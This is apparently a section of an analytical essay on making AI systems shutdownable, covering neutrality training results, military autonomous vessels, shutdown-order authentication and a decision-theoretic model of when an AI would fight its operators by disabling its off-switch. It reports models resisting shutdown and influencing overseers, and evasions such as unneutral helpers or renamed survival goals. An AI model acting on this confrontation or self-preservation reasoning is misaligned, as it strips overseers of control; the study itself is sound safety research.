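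The proof applies when resisting shutdown would leave the machine worse off for at least one length of life and no better off for any. If resisting had no downside, or if it let the machine make more paperclips within a life of a given length, neutrality alone would not rule it out.

### Coins, scores and training

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train agents to satisfy POST. Their simplest agents moved around small grids and collected coins. In one grid, the agent shuts down after two moves, which is enough to reach a coin worth 2. If it steps on a button, it gets one more move and can reach a coin worth 4 instead.

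The researchers scored each agent on two measures. Neutrality, as a score, is the Shannon entropy of the lengths that the agent chooses,

−Σ P(l) log₂ P(l),

where P(l) is the probability that its life has length l. With two lengths, the score is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, where "available" means the most it could have collected in a life of the length it chose. The table applies both measures to four simple strategies.

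| Strategy | Expected coin value | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the button, take the 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Never press it, take the 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Press it half the time, take the best coin each time | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Press it half the time, always take the 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |

To teach the strategy in the third row, the researchers ran each agent through the same grid 32 times in a row and gave it less reward for repeating a length. On run number i, a coin of value c earned

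λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of times the agent has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect at that length, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose a long life in the first two runs earns 0.9 for collecting the best coin on the third run if it chooses another long life, and about 1.11 if it chooses a short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths, and its best strategy is to choose at random.

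Agents trained this way scored about 0.75 for neutrality in 200 grids they had not seen in training, while agents with an ordinary reward scored 0. They were also somewhat more useful, scoring 0.74 against 0.64 to 0.67. The researchers had not expected this and suspect that random choice kept the agents from fitting too closely to the training grids.

A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* applied the method to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. It then tested something closer to shutdown resistance. Each of 500 written problems gave the model an option that made a longer life more likely. Choosing it raised the model's expected score but lowered its score at every given length of life, as in the paperclip example. Training reduced the average probability of choosing this option from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. The share of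 problems on which it was the most likely choice fell from more than half to 1 per cent or less for both models.

This is encouraging, because the models had not practised on problems of this kind. But the theory requires a probability of zero, and an armed vessel that interfered with its shutdown a quarter of the time would be unacceptable. Llama also became reluctant to influence its shutdown even when doing so improved its score at each length, which differs slightly from what the training was meant to teach. In an earlier test, a smaller Llama model could influence a human overseer to stay on longer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 per cent, about the rate expected from choosing at random.

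POST does not stop an agent from creating helpers that lack its neutrality, as a comment published with the later version accepts. The reply is that exact copies would also be neutral, and that a neutral agent wouldn't give up anything to hide what it was doing, so people would have a good chance of noticing.

### What neutrality costs

The strategy in the third row of the table collects 3 on average, while always pressing the button collects 4. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and points out that it can grow without limit. If the second coin is worth 100, the neutral agent averages 51 and an ordinary one gets 100, yet both have a perfect usefulness score. With two lengths, the loss approaches half of what the agent could have collected, and with more lengths it can be worse. If there were ten lengths and only the longest was worth anything, the agent would collect, on average, a tenth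 of what it could have. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who refuses to pay taxes because he would be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. He overlooks that paying would keep him out of jail. Thornley discusses a similar case, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. The owner should pay, because she would rather lose $10 than have her windscreen smashed. A neutral agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

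That answers the charge of bad reasoning but not the complaint about performance, because the navy that owns a vessel cares how long it runs. Suppose a slow leak will sink the vessel in a week, and repairing it would take an hour away from the patrol. For any given lifespan, the vessel gets more patrolling done if it skips the repair, so a neutral vessel would skip it. Thornley argues that neutral agents can still be useful, since they pursue their goals as well as an agent that was sure it could not affect its own chance of shutdown. A navy could also make maintenance part of the job, so that the vessel valued a sound hull for the navy's sake. But the navy would have to think of each such task in advance, whereas an ordinary vessel with *s* = 0 would do all of them unprompted.

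### Whether a threat could deter a neutral vessel

Thornley writes that a neutral agent acts roughly as you might if you were certain that you could not affect your chance of dying at any moment. A threat of destruction would therefore hardly deter it. In the contested channel, advancing was worth 10 to the vessel's mission if it survived, and staying back was worth 6. Suppose neither is worth anything if the vessel's operation ends that night, and some fault could end it even if the vessel stays back. Advancing is then better if the vessel survives the night and no worse if it doesn't, so the neutral vessel advances whether the chance of sinking is 20 per cent or 99 per cent. An ordinary vessel with *s* = 0 stayed back once that chance passed 40 per cent, so a neutral machine is much harder to deter than one that merely gives survival no weight.

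For the same reason, the vessel would not sacrifice anything to avoid a torpedo. A sharp turn that cuts into its patrol and only prolongs its operation has the same structure as the paperclip machine's resistance. A rival could still deter the vessel by threatening something that matters to it however long it operates, such as the port it protects.

The machine would not strike first to save itself. Saving itself means shifting probability towards a longer life, and a survival weight would add the same amount to every option at a given length of life, so it would not change how those options compare. The machine might still strike first for other reasons. Under a stronger form of neutrality, which Thornley also derives, it adds up the value of an option at each length and ignores how likely the lengths are. This can distort its view of a crisis, as an illustration with Ellsberg's numbers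 shows.

Suppose the vessel will survive the night if its rival holds fire and sink if its rival shoots. In the first row of the earlier table, peace was worth 100, striking a peaceful rival 60, waiting for a rival that strikes 0, and an exchange of fire 20. Waiting is therefore worth 100 in a long life and 0 in a short one, while striking is worth 60 and 20. If the vessel gives both lengths of life equal weight, waiting totals 100 and striking totals 80, so it waits even if an attack is almost certain. If the rival then leaves its forces in the open, so that striking a peaceful rival is worth 90, the total for striking rises to 110 and the vessel strikes, even if the chance of an attack is only 1 per cent.

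The vessel in this example behaves as though the risk of attack were always one half, because it has to ignore the probability of being sunk, which is also the probability that its rival will shoot. Real cases would be less extreme, since many other things affect how long a vessel runs, and the weights need not be equal. But better warning and reassurance, which help calm an ordinary decision-maker, could have little effect on such a machine. Neutrality removes self-defence as a motive for a first strike, but it doesn't make the machine a good judge of when to hold fire.

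### Leaving its own existence out of its plans

*Existential Indifference* (Mao, 2026) makes a more radical proposal than neutrality. It argues that designers should stop restraining machines that want to survive and instead build machines to which their own survival does not matter. The design is modelled on psychological research on people who have stopped valuing their own future. Mao stresses that the paper borrows only the structure of that state and does not treat it as desirable in people. Neutrality is supported by proofs and some tests on trained models, but this proposal has no proof that it works and has not been tested on shutdown behaviour.

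The formal definition compares two states of the world, x and y, that are identical except that the machine is running in one and not in the other. The machine is existentially indifferent if

U(x) − U(y) = G(x) − G(y),

where U is the value that the machine gives to a state and G is how well that state achieves its goal. Being on may matter to the machine only as much as it matters to the goal.

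This is the same as setting *s* to zero. A vessel with *s* = 0 meets the definition exactly, and it still gained 2.5 by keeping its operator from pressing the button. Mao sees this problem and adds a rule, the Truncated Self-Reference Constraint, which bars the statement "I continue to exist" from the machine's planning. The machine may evaluate which actions serve its goal, but it may not treat its own operation as a resource for achieving it. Mao also suggests rewarding a machine for making itself easy to replace.

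Mao acknowledges that a capable machine could bring its survival back under another name, such as "task continuity" or "resource availability". A vessel forbidden to plan for its own survival could still plan to keep an armed vessel in the channel, and if it was the only one there, the two plans would be the same. Mao suggests barring anything that rises and falls with the machine's own operation, whatever its name. For a patrol vessel, that would include fuel, battery charge and damage to the hull, but a vessel needs to reason about its fuel to complete a patrol. Mao says it is an open problem whether any version of the constraint would hold up as a machine became more capable or modified itself.

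One of Mao's own examples shows how hard the constraint is to apply. A machine devoted to preserving human knowledge supports its replacement by a better system, but may resist a shutdown it considers unjustified, because its goal would suffer. It could hardly justify resisting without counting its continued operation as useful, which the constraint forbids. If a vessel were allowed to reason this way, its operator would have to persuade it that a shutdown was justified before switching it off.

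The same problem would arise if an enemy attacked the vessel. If the constraint worked perfectly, the vessel could not count its own loss as a reason to turn away from a torpedo, give in to a threat or shoot first. It could still do any of these to protect the navy's property or the ships behind it. If the constraint failed through renaming, the vessel would defend itself much as any vessel with *s* = 0 does, and it would have the same reason to resist its operator. Someone watching the vessel defend itself in battle could not easily tell whether the constraint had worked or failed.

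Mao measured how models write, scoring 600 texts from six language models for features such as how often a model referred to its own future or defended itself. A model trained on 500 artificial examples shifted in the expected direction on all five measures. But all 300 texts from the three Claude models scored zero on two of the main measures, so those measures could not distinguish between the Claude models. Mao also recognises that a model may learn to sound calm about its end while still preferring to go on, which these scores would not detect. Migliarini and colleagues' role-reversal test would be a better check because it compares a model's decisions, and Mao proposes running it on the same trained model.

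### Written rules

Companies that build AI models have so far relied more on instructions and training than on any of these designs. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it develops itself. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code should guide development in 2027 and beyond. The draft requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules to complete it. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing concern in the industry about control over future systems. The wording may change, since Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft has asked for comments.

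The rule about failing at a task is well chosen, because the wish to finish was the most common reason in models' explanations for ignoring a shutdown order. But a code of behaviour doesn't specify how to make a model follow it. Thornley describes training machines to do what people want as the first line of defence, and training them to dislike resisting shutdown as the second. He offers POST as a third, in case both fail. Microsoft's code belongs with the first two, and it will work only as well as the training based on it.

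The definition of accepting shutdown also matters a great deal. Holtman's factory machine, which obeyed its shutdown button but lobbied to delay its being pressed, would satisfy a rule that covered only what a machine does when ordered to shut down.

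## Obeying the operator while resisting the enemy

An obvious compromise is to build a vessel that defends itself against enemies but shuts down when its operator tells it to. Asimov's laws have this form, since they put obedience above self-protection. To follow such a rule, the vessel has to identify who is giving an order, and an enemy will try to mislead it.

### A ranking or a preference

A designer could write the compromise as a ranking. The vessel chooses the action most likely to comply with its operator's orders, and considers its own safety only when several actions are equally likely to comply.

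The designer could instead use compensation like Holtman's to make the vessel's preference depend on who ends its operation. The vessel then loses *s* if an enemy destroys it, but nothing if its operator switches it off.

A vessel that ranks obedience above its own survival could obey every order it receives and still sail out of radio range to avoid receiving one, so the rule would also have to require it to keep the channel open. An enemy could easily exploit a strict ranking by forging a shutdown order. If no amount of safety can outweigh obedience, the vessel would switch off even if the message had only a 1 per cent chance of being genuine. The designer therefore has to decide how sure the vessel must be that an order is genuine before it obeys.

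### A forged order

Suppose the rival may send a shutdown order in the operator's name, planning to sink the vessel once it stops. On a given night, there is a 2 per cent chance that the operator sends a real order and a 10 per cent chance that the rival sends a false one. If the vessel cannot check who sent an order, any order it receives has only a 2 in 12 chance (about 17 per cent) of being real.

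A digital signature improves these odds. The operator keeps a secret number, called a private key, and uses it to compute a signature from the text of each order. The vessel carries a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot produce them, so a rival who captured the vessel and read its memory still couldn't forge an order. Each order also needs a serial number, or the rival could record a genuine order and replay it later.

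Suppose the check wrongly accepts one forgery in 1,000, perhaps because somebody has stolen a key, and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of genuine orders because interference has garbled them. An order that passes is then genuine with a probability of

(0.02 × 0.98) / (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.001) = 99.5 per cent.

Let H be the harm from ignoring a genuine order and L the loss from obeying a forged one. The vessel should obey when the probability that the order is genuine exceeds

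L / (L + H).

Under the preference version of the compromise, the vessel loses nothing in a genuine shutdown, but a forged one leads to its destruction, so L includes *s*. If H is 120 and the mission loss is 30, the vessel must be 20 per cent sure that a shutdown order is genuine before obeying it at *s* = 0, 50 per cent sure at *s* = 90 and 80 per cent sure at *s* = 450. So even a vessel with no objection to its operator switching it off will need more proof the more it values surviving the enemy.

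Good authentication largely solves this problem. *s* would have to exceed about 23,500 for the vessel to ignore an order that passed the signature check. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, most models likewise resisted less when they could check the order.

But a signature shows only that the sender has the key, not that the sender has the authority to give the order or is acting freely. The rival may also prefer to make the vessel fire. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned in a letter that foreign adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause an incident, because the United States could then lose access to foreign bases and airspace.

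An order to open fire should therefore need stronger proof than an order to stop. A vessel could even hold its fire as soon as it received an unverified order to stop, and keep its engines running while it checked the order. But the rival could then use a forged message to silence the vessel's guns for a few minutes, which might give a boarding party enough time.

### A jammed link

If the rival jams the radio, the vessel receives no order to obey, so it follows the second rule in its ranking, which is to protect itself. This means the vessel can start putting its own safety first whenever a rival or a thunderstorm cuts off the radio.

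Silence is also evidence of an attack. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival will attack tonight, that it would jam the link before 90 per cent of attacks, and that the link fails by itself on 5 per cent of peaceful nights. Once the link goes silent, the probability of an attack is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) = 49 per cent.

The vulnerable vessel in the earlier table had a critical risk of 0.67 at *s* = 0, so it would wait. At *s* = 100 its critical risk was 0.45, and it would open fire even though an innocent explanation was slightly more likely.

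Leys's *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* describes a crew in a similar position. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 had been out of contact with its command for two days when American warships dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. Its crew believed the US Navy was trying to kill them. The submarine carried nuclear torpedoes, and its officers had permission to use them without asking Moscow. The second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, thought the Americans were not really attacking and refused to consent, which under Soviet rules prevented the launch.

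The temperature on board had reached 45°C, and the crew was exhausted. These conditions would not have exhausted a machine, but it would still have had to identify the explosions as a signal, as Arkhipov did, because a vessel that treated every nearby explosion as an attack would have fired.

### A dead or disputed operator

Commanders die, retire and lose their posts, so a vessel should take orders from an office rather than a particular person. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, defines the chain of command as a "properly designated succession of individuals". A vessel can follow such a succession if each new officer receives the keys.

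After a coup, two people might hold valid keys and give opposite orders. A vessel that wants to keep running has a reason to recognise whichever one will leave it on. Full compensation for shutdown would remove that reason, but the vessel would still need a rule for choosing whom to obey.

One partial solution is to give keys to three officials and require any two to sign. If each key has a 5 per cent chance of being in enemy hands and a 10 per cent chance of being out of reach, a rival has about a 0.7 per cent chance of being able to forge an order, and the real operators have about a 2.8 per cent chance of being unable to send one. Both figures are lower than with a single key. However, the calculation assumes that the keys fail independently, and one missile on a naval headquarters could kill all three officials.

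Someone must write orders in advance for the case where nobody is left to give them. British prime ministers write a letter to the commander of each of the country's four nuclear-armed submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. A patrol vessel could carry similar instructions, such as to stow its weapons and sail to a neutral port. Without such instructions, the ranking would leave the vessel protecting itself indefinitely.

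The vessel's manufacturer may notice a dangerous fault before the navy does, but NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on without the federal government's knowledge and approval. The government has good reason to fear that a supplier might switch off its weapons during a war. But the rule also means that engineers who saw a whole fleet misbehaving would need the government's approval before they could stop it.

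### A shutdown order under fire

Suppose the order is genuine and arrives while a missile is on its way. The operator may have just agreed a ceasefire, or may know that the "missile" is a friendly drone. Or the operator may have sent the order before anyone saw the launch, and might withdraw it if there were time.

A vessel that ranks obedience first shuts down and probably sinks. The preference version gives no clear answer, because the operator shuts the vessel down and the enemy then destroys it. If the designer counts this as destruction by the enemy, the vessel has a reason to resist the order. If the designer counts it as shutdown by the operator, a vessel about to be hit has a reason to get itself shut down first.

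A navy might allow the vessel to delay shutdown until the danger has passed. Suppose the vessel has an 80 per cent chance of being lost if it shuts down at once and a 30 per cent chance if it keeps manoeuvring. For a small vessel worth 25, the delay saves 12.5 on average. But suppose the delay also adds a 2 per cent risk that the vessel fights on after a ceasefire and restarts a war, causing a loss of 1,000. The expected loss from that risk is 20, so the navy should insist on immediate shutdown and accept losing some vessels. For a vessel worth 150, the delay saves 75 on average, so the navy should allow it.

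Shutting down the weapons separately from the engines would avoid much of this conflict. On a verified order, the vessel could stop firing at once but keep steering, releasing decoys and reporting the missile until its operator confirmed the rest of the shutdown. It would be harder to sink than if it shut down completely, and it could not break the ceasefire by shooting. But the vessel itself would judge when the danger had passed, and one with a large *s* would have a reason to delay that judgment.

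### Always and never

Nuclear commanders have faced a version of this problem since the 1950s. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. If only the president can release the weapons, a rogue officer cannot start a war, but an enemy who kills the president may prevent retaliation. If many officers can release them, retaliation is more certain, but an unauthorised launch is also more likely.

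A coded lock, which Americans call a permissive action link, is the usual device for preventing unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. It blocks the weapon's arming circuits until someone enters the right code, and later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. President Kennedy ordered such locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, partly because allied troops were handling them.

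Officers responsible for "always" have generally disliked the locks. American missile submarines had none for most of the Cold War, because a code might never reach a submerged boat. The navy relied instead on requiring several crew members to act together. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote that the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The air force has denied this.

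A weapon with a coded lock can't act until it receives a message, so it stays harmless if the link fails. A patrol vessel with an off-switch carries on if the link fails, because it needs a message before it will stop. Its designers have to choose what it does when it loses contact. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it falls back to a harmless state when something breaks, like the bombers that turned home unless they received an order to continue. A fail-deadly system attacks if the signal stops.

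| What the vessel does when the link goes silent | If a storm caused the silence | If the rival is about to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stows its weapons and goes home (fail-safe) | The navy loses a night's patrol | The rival clears the channel with a jammer |
| Stays on patrol but fires only if hit | Little changes | The rival gets the first shot |
| Treats silence as an attack and fires (fail-deadly) | The vessel may start a war | The vessel may get the first shot |

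For the reasons Arkin gave, the middle row suits an expendable vessel that protects nothing but itself.

A navy can also make the off-switch work something like a coded lock, by having the vessel's permission to use its weapons expire after a short time unless the operator renews it. Suppose the operator renews this permission every ten minutes, and each renewal has a 5 per cent chance of failing to arrive. If one missed renewal sends the vessel home, it has a 97.5 per cent chance of leaving its post during a twelve-hour night. If the vessel goes home only after three missed renewals in a row, that chance falls to a little under 1 per cent, but an operator who has lost contact may have to wait half an hour for the weapons to become safe.

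### When deterrence needs a response that nobody can stop

The off-switch is a safeguard, but its existence can weaken deterrence even if no enemy can abuse it. Once a nuclear attack has destroyed a country, retaliation will not bring anyone back, so the surviving leaders may decide not to retaliate. An attacker who expects this is harder to deter. The country's threat would be more convincing if its leaders could not call off retaliation.

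The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, also known as Perimeter, with this problem in mind. According to Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not reach the country's leaders, it passed launch authority to the lower-ranking officer who ran it. Killing the leadership would therefore not have prevented retaliation. Even Dead Hand was not fully automatic, because that officer made the final decision.

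Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand. Their concern, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, is that a country whose leaders might die in the first minutes of a war needs to be able to retaliate faster.

Neither the Soviet system nor an American one would need any survival weight, because a program that launches when certain conditions hold does so whether or not the launch destroys the computer it runs on. Such a program conflicts with shutdownability because its owners want a response that nobody can call off, like the driver in Payne's game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel. Setting *s* to zero would not resolve this conflict. A navy could also want patrol vessels that it cannot call off. If it announced that they would sink any intruder and that nobody ashore could recall them, a rival could gain nothing by pressuring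 the government.

How much a country gains from an irrevocable threat depends on how likely retaliation already is. Suppose an attacker would gain 50 if nobody retaliated and lose 1,000 if somebody did. The attack is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 50 / 1,050, or about 5 per cent. A country with submarines at sea may already have a 60 per cent chance of retaliating. An irrevocable threat that raised this to 95 per cent would not change the attacker's choice, but it would add the danger of a launch by mistake. Dead Hand changes the attacker's choice only if killing a country's leaders would otherwise almost completely disarm it. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend stronger second-strike forces as the surest protection against automated threats.

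Schwartz and Horowitz are more worried about a country that uses automation to coerce others. Their survey asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. In one version, a computer would launch the attack automatically if it detected an intervention. Members of the public were 13 percentage points more likely to believe this threat than one under human control. The politicians did not find it more believable on average, but they were nine percentage points more willing to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, partly because nobody can bargain with a computer.

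A government might get some of this benefit by claiming to have removed the off-switch while secretly keeping one, since rivals could hardly check. But each side would then have to treat the other's claims as possibly true, and neither could tell a real irrevocable system from a bluff until it fired. Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that NATO countries should not automate nuclear launch, because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and misplaced trust in computers. They propose a binding treaty against it to strengthen an informal understanding between Washington and Beijing, although they accept that compliance might be impossible to verify.

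### What military rules require

Current American policy leans towards keeping an off-switch. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate and deactivate system functions". People must also be able to disengage or deactivate any weapon that uses AI if it behaves in unintended ways. If a weapon cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or get further input from its operator before continuing.

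The directive contains a version of the always/never dilemma. It aims to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", which rules out minimizing that risk by never firing. It also lists jamming, spoofing and lost communications among the causes of failure, but doesn't specify what a weapon should do when it loses its communications link. The 2012 version included a sentence barring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from choosing new targets by themselves if they lost contact, but the 2023 version omits it.

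Human Rights Watch (2023) also criticised the directive for requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without defining an appropriate level or specifying who decides.

These rules require a working switch, but none deals directly with a machine that has a reason to keep people from using the switch. Two other rules come closer by requiring testers to look for unexpected behaviour that emerges in the whole system and to show that people can reprogram a weapon quickly enough to correct that behaviour.

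The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government launched in February 2023 and revised that November, asks for similar safeguards. Endorsing states agree that they should be able to respond when a military AI system behaves in unintended ways, for example by disengaging or deactivating it. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, but it is not legally binding. The February text also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November revision dropped this.

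The American rules may soon change. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the January 2023 directive was still the latest version in March 2026. NSPM-11 then gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update, and required annual reviews. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and warned that people routinely confuse terms such as "operator-supervised" and "semi-autonomous". The difference is large for a vessel with a jammed radio, because an operator-supervised weapon can choose its own targets while its supervisor cannot intervene.

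Congress may turn some of the policy into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. The draft would require autonomous weapons to have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and a way for people to intervene or terminate their operation. It would also create a record of failures and near misses, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still pressing Congress to put robust safeguards in the bill.

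The draft would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A fully automatic American dead hand would break that rule. A Soviet-style system might not, because it would automate the transfer of authority and leave the launch decision to an officer.

### Whether an uncrewed vessel may defend itself

Directive 3000.09 makes it fairly easy for the US military to build a vessel that shoots in its own defence. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. A weapon that defends an uncrewed vessel is exempt if an operator supervises it and it fires only at equipment, not people. The equivalent exemption for crewed ships is narrower because it covers only urgent or overwhelming attacks.

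International law is less settled. Under the UN Charter, the right of self-defence belongs to states and arises when an armed attack occurs. Sailors under fire also have a personal claim to defend their lives, but an uncrewed vessel that shoots back must rely on its state's right alone. Lawyers disagree about whether sinking a single uncrewed vessel is serious enough to count as an armed attack. In its 2003 *Oil Platforms* judgment, the International Court of Justice left open whether the mining of one military vessel could be enough, but that case involved a crewed American frigate. The United States takes a broader view and holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence.

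The vessel's legal status is also uncertain. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship partly by its commissioned commander and its crew under military discipline. Some lawyers think a commander and crew ashore could satisfy this definition, while others say it requires people on board.

Even if the state has a right to respond, its force must be necessary and proportionate. Shooting down an incoming missile to save an uncrewed vessel raises few difficulties, since it harms nobody. Sinking a crewed boat to save that vessel means killing people to protect property, which is much harder to justify unless losing the vessel would expose others to attack.

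Shooting first is the most disputed case. Leys adopts the *Caroline* standard, which the US Secretary of State set out in 1842. It allows force before an attack only if the need is "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The international lawyer Yoram Dinstein rejects even this, arguing that the UN Charter excludes preventive force. Thomas Franck, also an international lawyer, replied that no law should oblige a state to wait for a first strike that might decide the war.

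The *Caroline* standard is hard to apply to an uncrewed vessel. A computer can compare thousands of options in the time a captain needs to shout an order, so it nearly always has a moment for deliberation. The vessel can also choose to take the hit, a choice that a captain responsible for a crew can rarely accept. On this reading, an expendable vessel has a weaker legal case for firing first than a crewed ship in the same position, and a designer who gave it a large *s* would push it towards shots that the law might not excuse.

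Leys thinks that autonomous weapons with the right rules could improve compliance with the law and prevent unintended escalation, and he considers how swarms might absorb a first strike. But he cites a warning from Paul Scharre, who helped write the original American directive, that a robot programmed to shoot only in self-defence could still fire when people wished it had not. If it killed someone, the two governments might find it hard to calm the crisis, even if the robot had correctly identified a threat to itself.

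## Using the threat of shutdown to deter an AI system

In the strait, the enemy made the threats, but an operator can also threaten its own machine, most obviously with being switched off if it misbehaves. Suppose a navy runs its whole fleet from one AI system ashore and threatens to shut the system down for good if it ever tampers with its controls. A system that valued its own survival would have something to lose, as Matei wanted, but it would also have a reason to act before the navy could carry out the threat.

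Current models show at most a weak preference for survival, and most writers on this problem have more capable systems in mind.

### When it pays to fight

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out when such a system would do better to fight its operators than to obey them. The system earns a reward of 1 for each time step in which it runs. It discounts later rewards by a factor γ, and as long as people control it, there is a fixed chance p at every step that they will shut it down permanently. If it complies, its expected total is

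1 / [1 − γ(1 − p)].

It can instead confront people, for example by disabling the off-switch. This costs it C and one step's reward, but afterwards nobody can ever stop it, so confrontation is worth

γ / (1 − γ) − C.

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1 per cent, compliance is worth about 50.25 and unopposed operation 99. Confrontation is therefore better for the system if it loses less than 48.75 in the process, or nearly 49 steps' worth of reward. A system that faces a 1 per cent risk at every step has only an even chance of lasting 69 steps.

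Less patient systems, which have a lower discount factor γ, fight less. With γ = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk of shutdown, confrontation is worthwhile for the system only if its cost is below 3.74. At γ = 0.5, a system would rather accept the risk of shutdown than fight, even if that risk were 50 per cent at every step. Saklakov points out that such a short-sighted system might also be useless for long tasks.

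All of this reward comes from the system's task, so the result needs no survival weight. Saklakov assumes for simplicity that confrontation always succeeds, and the result depends on this assumption. But it removes the operator's threat from the model, because a system that always wins is never punished.

Saklakov does not include the chance that confrontation fails, but it is easy to add. If f is that chance and failure means permanent shutdown, confrontation is worth 99(1 − f) − C. Even when C is 0, compliance is better once f exceeds about 49 per cent. When C is 20, a 29 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter the system.

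A survival weight does not strengthen this threat, because it increases what the system loses if it complies and its operators switch it off anyway, as well as what it loses if it fights and fails. Suppose the weight makes each step in operation worth 5 instead of 1. Compliance is then worth about 251 and a successful confrontation 495. Both have risen in the same proportion, so the threshold stays at 49 per cent. If confrontation carries a fixed penalty of 20, the weight makes the system more willing to fight, and the failure chance needed to deter it rises from about 29 to 45 per cent.

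### Why a threat needs an assurance

A threat deters only if obeying it brings safety. Schelling held that any successful threat must include reassurance, but Saklakov's system gets none because it faces the same 1 per cent risk however well it behaves. The table keeps γ at 0.99 and varies the risk to a system that complies.

| Chance of shutdown per step for a compliant system | Value of complying | A confrontation certain to succeed pays if it costs less than | A cost-free confrontation pays unless its chance of failure exceeds |
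|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | never pays | never pays |
| 0.1% | 91 | 8 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 49 | 49% |
| 5% | 17 | 82 | 83% |
| Certain at the next step | 1 | 98 | 99% |

In the first row, the system does not fight even if it is sure to win, because it would lose one step's reward and gain nothing. In the last row, it has almost nothing left to lose, and a 2 per cent chance of success is worth more to it than obedience. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes a similar case. A self-preserving AI system that knew a newer version was about to replace it might act urgently against people, even if it was far from certain that its plan would work.

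Operators cannot honestly promise never to shut down a system that obeys. They may need to stop it because the budget has run out, a better version is ready, or they suspect a fault they cannot prove. Such a promise would take away the off-switch in some of the cases where they most need it. But if they keep the right to use it at any time, a system that wants to survive cannot guarantee its survival by obeying. Full shutdownability therefore weakens deterrence by shutdown.

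A system that Holtman's method fully compensates for shutdown, or that is neutral in Thornley's sense about how long it runs, does not interfere when its operators shut it down. But because the system is indifferent to shutdown, shutdown is also useless as a punishment.

Operators could reduce the conflict by making ordinary shutdown less final than punishment. Suppose they store a well-behaved system when they shut it down and soon restart it nine times in ten, but delete a system that rebels. The risk of permanent loss under compliance then falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent per step, so compliance is worth almost 91 to the system instead of 50, and operators can still shut it down whenever they like. Anthropic's promise to preserve its models' weights is a step in this direction, if the system believes it.

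Operators also react to the system. Saklakov models this as a game in which people either trust the system or shut it down first, while the system either cooperates or fights. If the system loses nothing by fighting, people who know this will not trust it, and conflict is the only equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither side would change alone). If it would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation can also be an equilibrium. But each side has to believe that the other will do its part, and fear can compound much as it did between the nuclear powers Schelling described. If nervous operators raise the risk of shutdown from 1 to 2 per cent per step, the chance of failure needed to deter a confrontation with no other downside rises from 49 to 66 per cent.

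People would also need to know which case they were in. Saklakov warns that checking a capable system's incentives could require solving a planning problem too large for any computer, and that people may attack a harmless system because they cannot tell it is harmless.

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, objects that the risk of shutdown and the losses from fighting would both change over time. An advanced system might set up its own industry away from Earth, perhaps on Mars, but it would depend on Earth for precision parts for decades. Fighting early would cut off that supply, while cooperating would gradually free the system from human control.

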